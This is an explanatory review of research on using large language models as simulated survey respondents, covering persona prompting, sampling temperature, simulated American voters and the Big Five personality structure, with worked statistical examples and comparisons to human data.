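# Large language models as simulated survey respondents in psychology: the evidence on personality, abilities and attitudes

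## How a language model is used as a survey respondent

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Since 2022, psychologists and survey researchers have been giving such models questionnaires and tests and instructing them to answer as a particular sort of person would, such as a retired teacher or a shy nineteen-year-old. A model instructed this way is a simulated respondent; other researchers use the terms virtual or synthetic participant. Many simulated respondents together make up a silicon sample, a term Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced in 2023 for the American voters they had simulated with GPT-3. The answers form a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each question, as in a human survey, and most research on the subject compares this table with one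 from human respondents.

Human participants cost money, take time to recruit and tire of long questionnaires. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), researchers hope that simulating participants will give them larger samples for less money, longer questionnaires, and data on people who seldom take part in studies, such as elites, small minorities and the people of past decades. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, adds the more modest use of testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents to catch faulty items before paying for a human sample. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave a 68-item workplace questionnaire to eleven recent models, with about 100 simulated employees per model, and paid only $15.05 for some 75,000 answers.

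In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American pollsters' association, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) describe synthetic responses as still relatively uncommon in polling. They see serious risks to validity in using them for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. The review *Synthetic Participants Generated by Large Language Models*, which covers 182 studies, describes the gains in fidelity from better prompts and models as "modest".

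### From prompt to answer

The prompt is the text that the researcher sends to the model. It contains a persona, which describes the person to simulate, an item, meaning one question or statement from the questionnaire, and the answers the respondent may give. An invented example:

> You are taking part in a survey. You are a 46-year-old woman who lives in a small town in Ohio, drives a school bus and has two teenage children. How far do you agree with this statement: "I feel comfortable around people I have just met"? Reply with one number: 1 = strongly disagree, 2 = disagree, 3 = neither agree nor disagree, 4 = agree, 5 = strongly agree.

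The model might plausibly reply with just "4". The numbered options form a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers from disagreement to agreement that lets a researcher treat an opinion as a number. The bus driver would score 4 out of 5 on this item.

Personas range from a few demographic facts to long life stories. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave each simulated employee eleven facts, including age, education, position and years with the employer. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a person through answers to other survey questions and has the model write a sentence or two of reasoning before giving a number. Some prompts have the model predict the person's answers instead of playing the person. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) addressed their models as political scientists making such predictions.

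Behind the reply 4 lies a set of probabilities. As Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, explain, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The software then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or takes the likeliest. Suppose that for the bus driver the digits 1 to 5 have probabilities of 5, 15, 20, 50 and 10 per cent. A setting called temperature, written *T*, sharpens or flattens these figures before the draw:

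$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the original probability of option *i*, and the sum runs over all the options. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.7, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as the usual choice in survey simulations, the chance of a 4 rises from 50 to 63 per cent and the chance of a 1 falls from 5 to about 2. As *T* approaches zero, the chance of a 4 approaches 100 per cent. Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding.

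To build a sample, the researcher swaps in the next persona and repeats the procedure. Answers vary across the sample because the personas differ and because the model's choice of answer is partly random. Temperature controls only the random variation. With greedy decoding, a hundred copies of the bus driver all answer 4, whereas a hundred real women who fit her description would give different answers. Some newer models do not let researchers set the temperature, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had to run these at the provider's default.

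A model does not always answer with just a digit, and the method used to get an answer affects the results. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods on ten models and four political surveys, using 32 million simulated answers. One popular method uses the probabilities of the first token instead of sampling an answer. It did badly, partly because the first token was often not a valid answer. Restricting the model to the valid options matched individual people's answers better, and asking for a percentage for every option matched subgroups best. The wording of the prompt and the choice of model also affect the answers.

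### The model, a person or a population

Researchers put questionnaires to language models with three different aims, and readers easily mistake one for another because the items are the same.

In the simplest case, the prompt contains no persona, and the researcher takes the answers as a description of the model itself, for example as agreeable or left-leaning. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives strong reason to distrust such profiles. The study gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory that mixes statements such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool". A person who agrees with one kind should tend to disagree with the other, but many models leaned towards the same end of the scale whatever the statement, and five gave the same number for every item. This tendency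 accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people.

When the prompt includes a persona, the model's answers are treated as those of the person described, which is simulation in the strict sense. If the model tends to favour one end of the scale, that tendency is then a source of error that may affect every persona.

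A researcher can also ask a model directly what percentage of a population, such as American women in their forties, would pick each option. One request returns the whole distribution without simulating individual respondents. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) call answering as a person "emulation" and predicting the percentages "estimation", and suspect that much of the conflict between published results comes from failing to distinguish the two. They tested both methods on 59 questions from an American survey about the economy. They used pairs of models, each made up of a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and a version that its developers had trained further to follow instructions, as they do with commercial chatbots.

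One measure of error was the share of simulated answers that would have to move to another option for the percentages to match the human ones. When the models answered these questions as survey participants, that share was 27 per cent for the base version of Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and 43 per cent for the instruction-trained version, the kind of model most people use. Splitting the answers evenly among the four options would also have given an error of 27 per cent. When the prompt asked for percentages directly, the instruction-trained version was more accurate than the base version, with an error of 19 per cent compared with 22, and the commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 14 per cent.

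Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found the same split within single models. They compared a model's estimate of a group's percentages with the answer the model was most likely to give as a typical member of that group. On 37 per cent of World Values Survey questions, the option with the highest estimated percentage differed from the model's most likely answer. Some designs combine the approaches. In a pilot for *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), each persona either picked one option or gave percentages for the researchers to average.

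Estimation is a useful baseline for simulated respondents because it takes so little computation. If one request for percentages comes closer to the human result than five hundred personas do, simulating the personas has not improved the prediction.

### A worked example of the statistics

In this example, five people rate two items, "I enjoy parties" and "I talk easily to strangers", on a five-point scale. A researcher builds one simulated respondent for each person. All the numbers are invented.

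| Person | Parties, human | Strangers, human | Parties, simulated | Strangers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| David | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Eva | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. In all four columns it is 3.

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean. To calculate it, you square each distance, average the squares and take the square root. It is 1.41 for each human column and 0.63 for each simulated one. Researchers have often reported this narrower spread, which they call variance compression.

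A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together, from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no such pattern) to 1. The two items correlate at 0.9 among the five people, because those who enjoy parties tend to talk to strangers too. The correlation among their simulated counterparts is exactly 0.

A real questionnaire has dozens of items and so hundreds of correlations between them. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for these correlations. Suppose three items about sociability correlate strongly with one another, three items about worrying do the same, and the two sets barely correlate with each other. The analysis returns two factors, which a psychologist would probably name extraversion and neuroticism. The resulting model also predicts the size of the correlations. If each sociability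 item correlates at 0.8 with its factor and nothing else connects the items, any two of them should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Cronbach's alpha condenses the correlations within one scale into a single figure for consistency. For *k* items with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, its standardised form is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

Alpha is 2 × 0.9 / (1 + 0.9), or 0.95, for the two human columns and 0 for the two simulated columns. Psychologists often look for values above about 0.7. But alpha does not show why items correlate. If some respondents agree with every statement and others reject every statement, alpha is high even though nobody has attended to the content. Test designers therefore include reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait, and flip their scores before the analysis. This precaution matters a great deal with language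 models. Meyer and colleagues could predict an instrument's apparent reliability almost entirely from the proportion of its items on which the trait and the tendency to favour one end of the scale push answers in opposite directions.

### Four levels of agreement

Simulated and human data can agree at four levels: averages, spread, relations between variables, and individual answers. In the table, the simulated sample matches the human one on averages, but it has less spread and shows none of the relation between the two items. It also matches individuals poorly, with only two of the ten simulated answers (Carla's on parties and Eva's on strangers) equal to the answer of the person they stand for.

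Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. If a researcher shuffles each column of a large human data set separately, every mean and standard deviation stays the same, but the correlations nearly disappear. Correct relations do not guarantee correct individuals either. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared language models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical routine that generates random rows with roughly the item distributions and correlations of a human sample, but whose rows do not represent particular people. They scored resemblance to 263 real employees on a composite scale from 0 to 1. A copula fitted only to people outside the simulated group reached 0.824, and the best of 47 text-generating language models reached 0.813. A sample that got every individual right, however, would also be right at every other level.

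Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, show that a simulation's accuracy can differ between individual answers, group percentages and patterns of answers. They simulated 500 members of a Dutch survey panel and checked the results against answers that the same people gave later. With no personal information in the prompt, GPT-5.4 matched 48 per cent of the answers to the panel's recurring questions. This rose to 53 per cent when the prompt included background facts, a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers word for word. The percentages for the whole group improved far more, with their distance from the human percentages falling from 0.53 to 0.31 on a measure where 0 means identical. The researchers also separately sorted the real and simulated respondents into clusters by their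 patterns of answers. In eleven of twelve combinations of model and persona, the two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common.

Xie and Qiu (2026), in *Simulating Human Participants with Large Language Models*, argue that this sort of result arises because a language model compresses its training text, which preserves the average of a group but loses how differences between people are related to one another. That is plausible, but the failure with individuals also has a simpler cause, which is that the persona may not contain enough information to predict the answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a conventional regression to data from 163 real employees, using the same eleven facts that the models received. Its forecasts of other employees' answers were only 1.0 per cent better than forecasts based on answer frequencies alone, so the eleven facts contained little that any model could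 have used.

How much a language model's errors matter depends on how its answers are used. A researcher looking for confusing items in a draft questionnaire can tolerate answers that don't match those of individual people, and perhaps answers that vary too little. A study of personality structure needs accurate correlations between answers. Filling in an answer that a participant skipped requires the model to predict what that particular person would have said.

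Most of the early studies tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and results can depend on the version. Lin describes an experiment in which GPT-4's personas reproduced known personality differences between Americans and South Koreans but GPT-3.5's did not. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested for improvement across releases in ten product lines, with models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Counting only differences larger than chance would explain, the newest release resembled the human sample less than an earlier release did in five lines, and more in none.

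## Simulated American voters, 2022 to 2024

The first extensive test of silicon samples concerned American voters, for whom good human data exist. The American National Election Studies (ANES) interview thousands of people around each presidential election about their background, opinions and vote, so a researcher can build a simulated counterpart for each respondent and compare the two. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-3 in *Out of One, Many*, published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They judged the match close enough for political scientists to try out hypotheses on the model before paying for human participants. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, published in the same journal, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) simulated ANES respondents with ChatGPT and found that the data would often lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion.

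### Algorithmic fidelity

Most discussions of bias in language models had treated it as a single property, such as a general lean to the left. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, and that a description of a person at the start of the prompt would bring out those of the matching group. In their terms, a model has high algorithmic fidelity if the relations it reproduces between ideas, attitudes and social background mirror those in human subgroups. They proposed four criteria:

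- *Social science Turing test*: people cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- *Backward continuity*: someone who reads an answer can infer the background and attitudes described in the prompt.
- *Forward continuity*: the answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- *Pattern correspondence*: the answers show the same relations between ideas, background and behaviour as human data.

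They set no pass marks, and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

The mix of people whose writing ends up on the internet differs from the mix of people who vote. Silicon sampling is meant to correct for this by taking the backgrounds from a representative survey:

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

Here *V* is a vote and *B* is a background. The survey supplies $P(B)$, the share of voters with each background, and the model supplies $P(V \mid B)$, the probability of a vote given that background. The method therefore corrects the composition of the sample, but not the model's errors about how a particular group votes.

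For their study of votes, Argyle and colleagues turned up to ten facts about each ANES respondent into a backstory in the first person. The facts were race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. GPT-3 continued text, so the backstory broke off in the middle of a sentence. An invented example:

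> I am a Hispanic woman. I am 41 years old and live in Arizona. I am slightly liberal and a weak Democrat. I go to church. Politics does not interest me much. In 2016, I voted for

### Four words about each party

Argyle and colleagues used a different task to test the criteria that depend on human judges. An earlier survey had asked Americans for four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. They wrote backstories for 2,107 of its respondents and had GPT-3 complete the same lists. Given the backstory of a young, upper-class strong Republican, for instance, GPT-3 described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. They then hired 2,873 people to evaluate 7,675 human and simulated lists.

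The judges thought a person had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's, a difference well within chance. They rated 40 per cent of the human lists and 41 per cent of GPT-3's as extreme. They guessed the writer's party correctly for about 60 per cent of the human lists and 53 per cent of GPT-3's, both well above the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among Republican, Democrat and independent. GPT-3's lists therefore held less information about the writer's party, even though the prompt included it.

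Tests of this kind reveal little about a sample as a whole. A judge who sees a handful of lists can notice an odd one but cannot tell that thousands of lists are too similar. Hullman and colleagues classify such comparisons as heuristic validation, which offers no statistical guarantee that a model will do as well on a new question.

### Votes in 2012, 2016 and 2020

To predict a vote, the researchers read off the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the token after "I voted for". They added up the probabilities of all tokens that pointed to the Republican ("Trump", "Donald", "Republican" and so on, in any capitalisation), did the same for the Democrat, and ignored the rest. With $s_R$ and $s_D$ for the two sums, the probability of a Republican vote is

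$$P(R) = \frac{s_R}{s_R + s_D}$$

If the probabilities of the tokens for Trump added up to 30 per cent and those for Clinton to 20 per cent, the simulated voter would have a 60 per cent probability of voting for Trump. The researchers averaged these probabilities to estimate the Republican share. To compare each simulated vote with the real person's vote, they counted any probability above 50 per cent as a Republican vote.

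| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share of the two-party vote, human | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share of the two-party vote, simulated | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Simulated vote equals the person's own vote | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Votes equal, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
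| Votes equal, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Cohen's kappa corrects the rate of agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce, given how many people vote each way. The correction matters most in one-sided groups. Among liberals in 2016, the simulated vote was right for 95 per cent of people, but kappa was only 0.25. Nearly all liberals voted for Clinton, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 93 per cent.

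The tetrachoric correlation is the figure that later writers usually quote. It assumes that a continuous leaning with a bell-shaped distribution lies behind each two-way vote, and it estimates how strongly the real and simulated leanings correlate. When both sets of votes split evenly between the parties, it depends only on the rate of agreement:

$$r = \sin\left[\pi\left(p_o - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

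Agreement of 89 per cent gives a correlation of 0.94, the value for 2020. An ordinary correlation between the same two columns of votes would be about 0.78. The correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 therefore add no evidence beyond GPT-3's getting 85 to 89 per cent of the votes right, and they make the match seem closer than kappa does.

Most of this accuracy came from people whose vote is easy to predict from their party. GPT-3 was almost always right about strong partisans, but so is the simple rule of assigning them to their own party's candidate. For pure independents, where that rule gives no answer, GPT-3 did only slightly better than a coin toss, and in 2020 the tetrachoric correlation was 0.02. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents the hardest group to predict. They also reran the 2016 test with parts of the backstory missing. Party was more useful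 than ideology, but neither accounted for all of the accuracy. With both removed, the remaining eight facts together still did better than any one of the eight alone, so GPT-3 was evidently combining information.

The 2020 election is the most interesting of the three because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the result was known. Although agreement with individual voters was the highest of the three years, the error in the overall vote share was also the largest. Biden led by 17.6 points among the human respondents but by 5.6 in the silicon sample. The researchers call this bias mild, though a polling company would not describe a 12-point error in a lead that way.

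### Relations between answers

Argyle and colleagues considered their third study the most rigorous test of pattern correspondence. Each prompt was written as an interview from 2016. It included a real respondent's answers to all but one of a dozen questions on background, religion, political interest, party and voting, and GPT-3 supplied the missing answer. They left out each question in turn for 4,270 respondents, using more than 50,000 prompts. They analyzed the 1,782 people with complete human and simulated data.

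The researchers measured the relation between each pair of questions with Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot m}}$$

$\chi^2$ measures how far the counts in a table of answers to two questions differ from the counts expected if the answers were unrelated. The number of respondents is *n*, and *m* is one less than the number of options for whichever question has fewer. V ranges from 0, for no relation, to 1. V between party and vote was 0.48 in the human data and 0.37 in the simulated data.

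Across all pairs, the simulated values were on average 0.026 lower than the human ones, which the paper describes as a "stunning correspondence". However, values that are too high and too low cancel out in that average. The gaps in the 110 comparisons listed in the appendix range from 0.24 too low to 0.17 too high. Ignoring direction, the average gap is about 0.055, a third of the average human value of 0.16. GPT-3 preserved the strongest political relations, such as that between ideology and party (0.32, compared with 0.37 among humans), but did worse on others. People interested in politics tend to talk about it (V = 0.40), but the value fell to 0.16 when GPT-3 supplied the answer about talking. Church attendance and talking about politics were unrelated among humans (0.01), but the value rose to 0.18 when GPT-3 supplied the answer about church.

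The averages in this study were often far off. According to GPT-3's answers, 76 per cent of the respondents were men and 97 per cent were white, compared with 48 and 80 per cent in reality, and their average age was 35 instead of 50. Of the simulated voters, 52 per cent had voted for "someone else" rather than Clinton or Trump, compared with 8 per cent of the real voters. With the unfinished sentence, the same model had given a Republican share within five points of the truth for the same election. The researchers had changed only the way of asking and the facts in the prompt.

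Argyle and colleagues suggested using silicon samples to try out question wordings, choose between measures and plan analyses, but only after a researcher has established fidelity for the model and topic. They did not propose replacing human surveys. Low cost was a large part of the attraction, as the GPT-3 side of the word-list study came to $29.

### Feelings towards social groups

Bisbee and colleagues replaced the vote with the "feeling thermometer", which allows finer differences. American surveys have used it since the 1960s to ask people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers based their personas on 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020, and included each person's political views, age, race, gender, marital status, education and income. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, rate sixteen groups, including the two parties, Muslims, immigrants,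 and gays and lesbians. They simulated each respondent thirty times, which produced 3.6 million ratings.

For every group in the comparison, the simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average, but this is a lenient test because a standard deviation here is roughly 20 degrees. The order of the groups from coldest to warmest was also largely right. When the researchers separated respondents by party and race, they found gaps of 10 to 20 degrees between simulated and human ratings. Simulated Democrats, for example, rated liberals more warmly and conservatives more coldly than real Democrats did.

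The simulated ratings also varied too little. The supplement, *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), reports that they were 40 per cent as variable as the human ratings, even with the temperature set to 1. Lower temperatures narrowed the spread further, and higher ones tended to produce gibberish.

Political scientists usually care less about averages than about which characteristics go with which opinions, which they study with regression. A regression coefficient estimates how much warmer or colder ratings are among people with a given characteristic than among people who lack it but are otherwise alike in the characteristics measured. Bisbee and colleagues fitted the same regressions to the human and simulated ratings of eleven groups in each of the two years. They found that 48 per cent of the coefficients differed significantly between the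 two data sets. Of these, 32 per cent, or about 15 per cent of all coefficients, had opposite signs, meaning that the simulated data reversed the direction of the relation.

Some of the errors counted in the 48 per cent would hardly matter in practice, because with thousands of respondents even a small difference can be statistically significant. Reversed signs are more serious, although a coefficient close to zero can change sign with only a small error. The simulated coefficients for ideology were close to the human ones, those for party were too strong, and those for the other characteristics were often wrong.

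Age shows how this happens. In the human data, older people feel warmer towards the Republican Party, but in 2016 this relation disappeared among people with the same politics and background. In ratings from the newer GPT-4, it remained even among personas with the same stated politics and background.

### Changes of wording, date and model

Small decisions by the researchers changed these results. When the personas included political facts, a ten-degree difference in two real people's warmth towards a group corresponded to a difference of about six degrees between their simulated counterparts. Without those facts, the simulated difference was less than one degree. The researchers also tried replacing "You are" with "I am", because people tend to exaggerate their political opponents' views and the model might reproduce this exaggeration when describing somebody else. The change reduced the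 exaggerated hostility between the political camps but made the ratings less accurate for every group except liberals and Muslims.

The ratings also changed over time. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. In July, 48 per cent of the ratings were higher and 27 per cent were lower, with some differences as large as 50 degrees. Among personas of the same party, the April and July ratings were almost uncorrelated. In the April data, the gap between feelings towards Democrats and Republicans was about 6.5 times as large as among humans. This had been the study's main finding, but the July data supported it so much less that the researchers moved it to the supplement.

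GPT-4 was no more accurate overall than GPT-3.5. Falcon-40B-Instruct, then a leading open model, was tested only on ratings of the two parties. Of its coefficients, 49 per cent differed significantly from the human ones, and 36 per cent of those had the opposite sign. Falcon also understated Americans' hostility to the other party, which ChatGPT had overstated. Because the direction of the error varied between models, a researcher could not correct for it without human data.

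Results were even worse on other topics. On an international survey question about whether governments should finance projects to create jobs, ChatGPT put nearly everyone in favour, so it was right for 92 per cent of supporters but only 5 per cent of opponents. The personas for these questions contained no political information.

### Why the two verdicts differ

Part of the explanation is that a choice between two candidates is among the most predictable political behaviours when the prompt includes each person's party. A two-way choice also hides a lack of spread, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer follows directly from its average, so a simulation that gets the Republican share right also gets the overall spread of votes right. With a rating from 0 to 100, a simulation can get the average right and the spread wrong.

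Sun and colleagues (2024), as summarised in the online review *AI-generated survey data*, tested GPT-3.5 on different questions. It closely matched the 2020 vote but reproduced the human answers to only one of ten other questions. Because the model was the same, this difference reflects the questions. GPT-3.5 also exaggerated party loyalty, with more than 99 per cent of simulated Democrats and of simulated Republicans voting for their own party's candidate, far more than in reality.

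The models also differed, as GPT-3 was a base model and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further with human feedback. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) give reason to think this training matters. They put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models without a persona and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. On their scale of similarity, where 1 means identical percentages, the base version of GPT-3 was closer to people with incomes under $30,000 (0.80) than to those with $100,000 or more (0.78). Text-davinci-003, a version trained with human feedback, was less similar to both groups and closer to the richer one (0.71) than to the poorer one (0.69). It also typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer. When given a persona, most models' answers moved somewhat towards those of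 the group it described, but the models still represented some groups better than others.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025) also found severe uniformity in simulated survey answers and suggest that it arises because models favour the most common response. Choosing that response helps a model predict as many individuals' answers correctly as possible, which may be why uniform answers and good scores for individual accuracy can occur together. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from the newer GPT-5.4 still diverged meaningfully from human ones, whether they were generated by a quick method or a slower one.

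Finally, the two teams used tests that can give different results on the same data. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association but not its direction. If younger people are warmer towards a group in one data set and older people are warmer by the same amount in the other, V can be identical in both, so the reversals that Bisbee and colleagues found would not have shown up in Argyle and colleagues' third study. V also measures the association between only two answers at a time, whereas a regression coefficient adjusts for other characteristics, and the simulated data were weakest on these adjusted relationships.

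The disagreement extends to planning human studies, the modest use that Argyle and colleagues recommended. Bisbee and colleagues imagined a researcher who uses simulated data to decide how many people to survey about whether hostility between the parties has grown since 2012. For a 99 per cent chance of detecting the change, the researcher would need 33 people based on ChatGPT's ratings, but 299 based on the human ratings.

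## Simulated personas and the structure of personality

Researchers can check a simulated vote against a real one, but they can't observe extraversion directly. Psychologists infer it from correlated answers to many items, and the Big Five came from factor analyses of such correlations, starting with the words people use to describe personality. According to the lexical hypothesis, people have coined words, such as "shy", "reliable" or "moody", for the differences between them that matter most, so a long enough list of adjectives should cover the main dimensions of personality. A language model trained on an enormous amount of text might have learned the same dimensions.

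Several teams invented people, had a model fill in personality measures for them, and looked for the human factor structure in the answers. Because the personas don't correspond to real people, these studies cannot test whether a model's answers match a particular person's. They compare relations within the simulated group with relations that other researchers have published for people.

### Traits written into the prompt

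Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave personality questionnaires to 18 models. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Their first experiment asked whether the scores meant anything. Each prompt contained one of 50 short self-descriptions, which mentioned such things as a favourite holiday or a peanut allergy and revealed little about personality. Five wordings of the instruction and five of the answer scale turned the 50 descriptions into 1,250 simulated respondents, who answered 419 items, each in a separate prompt. The researchers then applied three standard criteria:

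- *Convergent validity*: two tests of the same trait should agree. They correlated scores on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with scores on a 44-item one.
- *Discriminant validity*: tests of different traits should agree much less. They required the same-trait correlation to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average.
- *Criterion validity*: scores should relate to other characteristics as they do in people. Agreeable respondents, for example, should report less aggression, and open ones more creativity.

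Base models failed, with average same-trait correlations no higher than 0.05. Among models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones generally did better. Google's Flan-PaLM 540B and OpenAI's GPT-4o both had average same-trait correlations of 0.90, which exceeded their correlations with other traits by 0.51 and 0.48 respectively. Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that some models give reliable and valid personality scores under suitable prompts.

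These criteria are better suited to validating a new test than to judging a simulated population. A same-trait correlation of 0.90 and a gap of about 0.5 imply that different traits had an average absolute correlation of about 0.4, which is high for traits that are only weakly related in people. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, found the same problem when they gave 150 descriptions from the same source to GPT-4. Each scale was internally consistent, but the five traits correlated with one another much more strongly than in a large British sample. The criterion test would not have detected such an error, because a correlation passed if it matched or exceeded the human one.

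Serapio-García and colleagues also tried a factor analysis, but stated reservations about it. In the data from Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72 per cent of the items grouped with the expected trait, compared with less than 45 per cent for two weaker models. But each of the 50 descriptions appeared 25 times with slightly different instructions, so the 1,250 rows did not contain the independent differences between individuals that factor analysis needs.

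In other experiments, they wrote the personality into the prompt. They took the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's list of 70 pairs of opposite adjectives marking the Big Five traits and expanded it to 104 pairs. For instance, "silent" and "talkative" mark the two ends of extraversion, and "lazy" and "hardworking" those of conscientiousness. Adding qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" gave nine levels for each trait. In eleven of the twelve models tested, the level in the prompt and the resulting score correlated at 0.80 or more on average. With Flan-PaLM 540B, going from the lowest level to the highest moved the typical score by 3.67 points out of a possible 4.

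The prompted personality also showed in social media posts that the models wrote in character. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.67 with the personality that a separate program inferred from the posts, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Other researchers have since used the adjectives, for example in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025).

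Prompting a model with trait adjectives lets a researcher control a persona, but it is a poor test of whether the model reproduces human trait structure, because the researcher has supplied much of that structure. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), for example, used the correlations found in people to generate trait levels for 50 personas, then translated those levels into adjectives, so the human pattern was present before any model answered an item. This suited the study's aim of testing whether a questionnaire could recover a known profile.

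The same circularity can arise when a model writes the personas. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models wrote descriptions of people to match given questionnaire scores, and the personas then answered the same questionnaire. The personas generally reproduced the intended scores, but their descriptions closely resembled some of the questionnaire's items.

### Two thousand invented people

A more informative test leaves the traits out of the request. de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024), in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, simply asked GPT-4 for personas, twenty at a time, until they had 2,000. Each had an age, a gender, an occupation and three brief descriptive phrases. An invented example in the same format:

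> 46, Female, School Bus Driver - Knows every child by name; never late; sings in a choir at weekends.

For each persona, GPT-4 then filled in the BFI-10, a version of the Big Five Inventory with two items per trait, one of them reverse-keyed. For extraversion, the items are "is outgoing, sociable" and the reverse-keyed "is reserved". The researchers gave GPT-4 all ten items in one prompt and asked it to rate the person described. They repeated this ten times per persona, shuffled the items each time, and averaged the answers.

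They analyzed the averages with principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It produces loadings, which indicate how strongly each item is associated with each component. With five components, the items grouped almost perfectly by trait. Items had an average absolute loading of 0.92 on their own trait, and none had a loading above 0.21 on any other.

This is less impressive than it looks, because several of the pairs are near-opposites in plain English. A model that understands "outgoing" and "reserved" will rate most people high on one and low on the other. GPT-4 also saw both items in the same prompt. Averaging over ten runs removes much of the random variation in a person's single answer, which probably raised the loadings further.

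The item averages also correlated at 0.93 with those of a published human sample, but there were only ten averages to compare. GPT-4 rated all five of the more flattering items above the middle of the scale and the other five below it, much as people do when they describe themselves. Reproducing people's tendency to present themselves favourably would be enough to produce a high correlation. GPT-4 also exaggerated this tendency. The average for "does a thorough job" was 4.89 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.23, so the simulated sample contained hardly anyone who was careless at work.

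The results were much less human-like for relations between traits. De Winter and colleagues had also given the personas questionnaires on sensation seeking (an appetite for new and risky experiences) and on three traits that psychologists call the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They compared the correlations with published ones:

| Pair | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
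| Age and conscientiousness | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Openness and sensation seeking | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness and psychopathy | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| Agreeableness and Machiavellianism | −0.72 | −0.43 |
| Extraversion and narcissism | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Extraversion and sensation seeking | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Extraversion and psychopathy | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Age and extraversion | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | −0.26 | 0.21 |
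| Neuroticism and openness | 0.29 | −0.12 |

The simulated results in the first three rows are close to the human ones. In the next three, the simulated relation has the right direction but is roughly twice as strong as in humans. The last four results are wrong in substance. GPT-4's outgoing personas were less conscientious, whereas outgoing people tend to be slightly more conscientious. Extraversion was also strongly linked to psychopathy in the personas, although the two are unrelated in people. Male and female personas had almost the same neuroticism, whereas women typically score higher than men in human samples.

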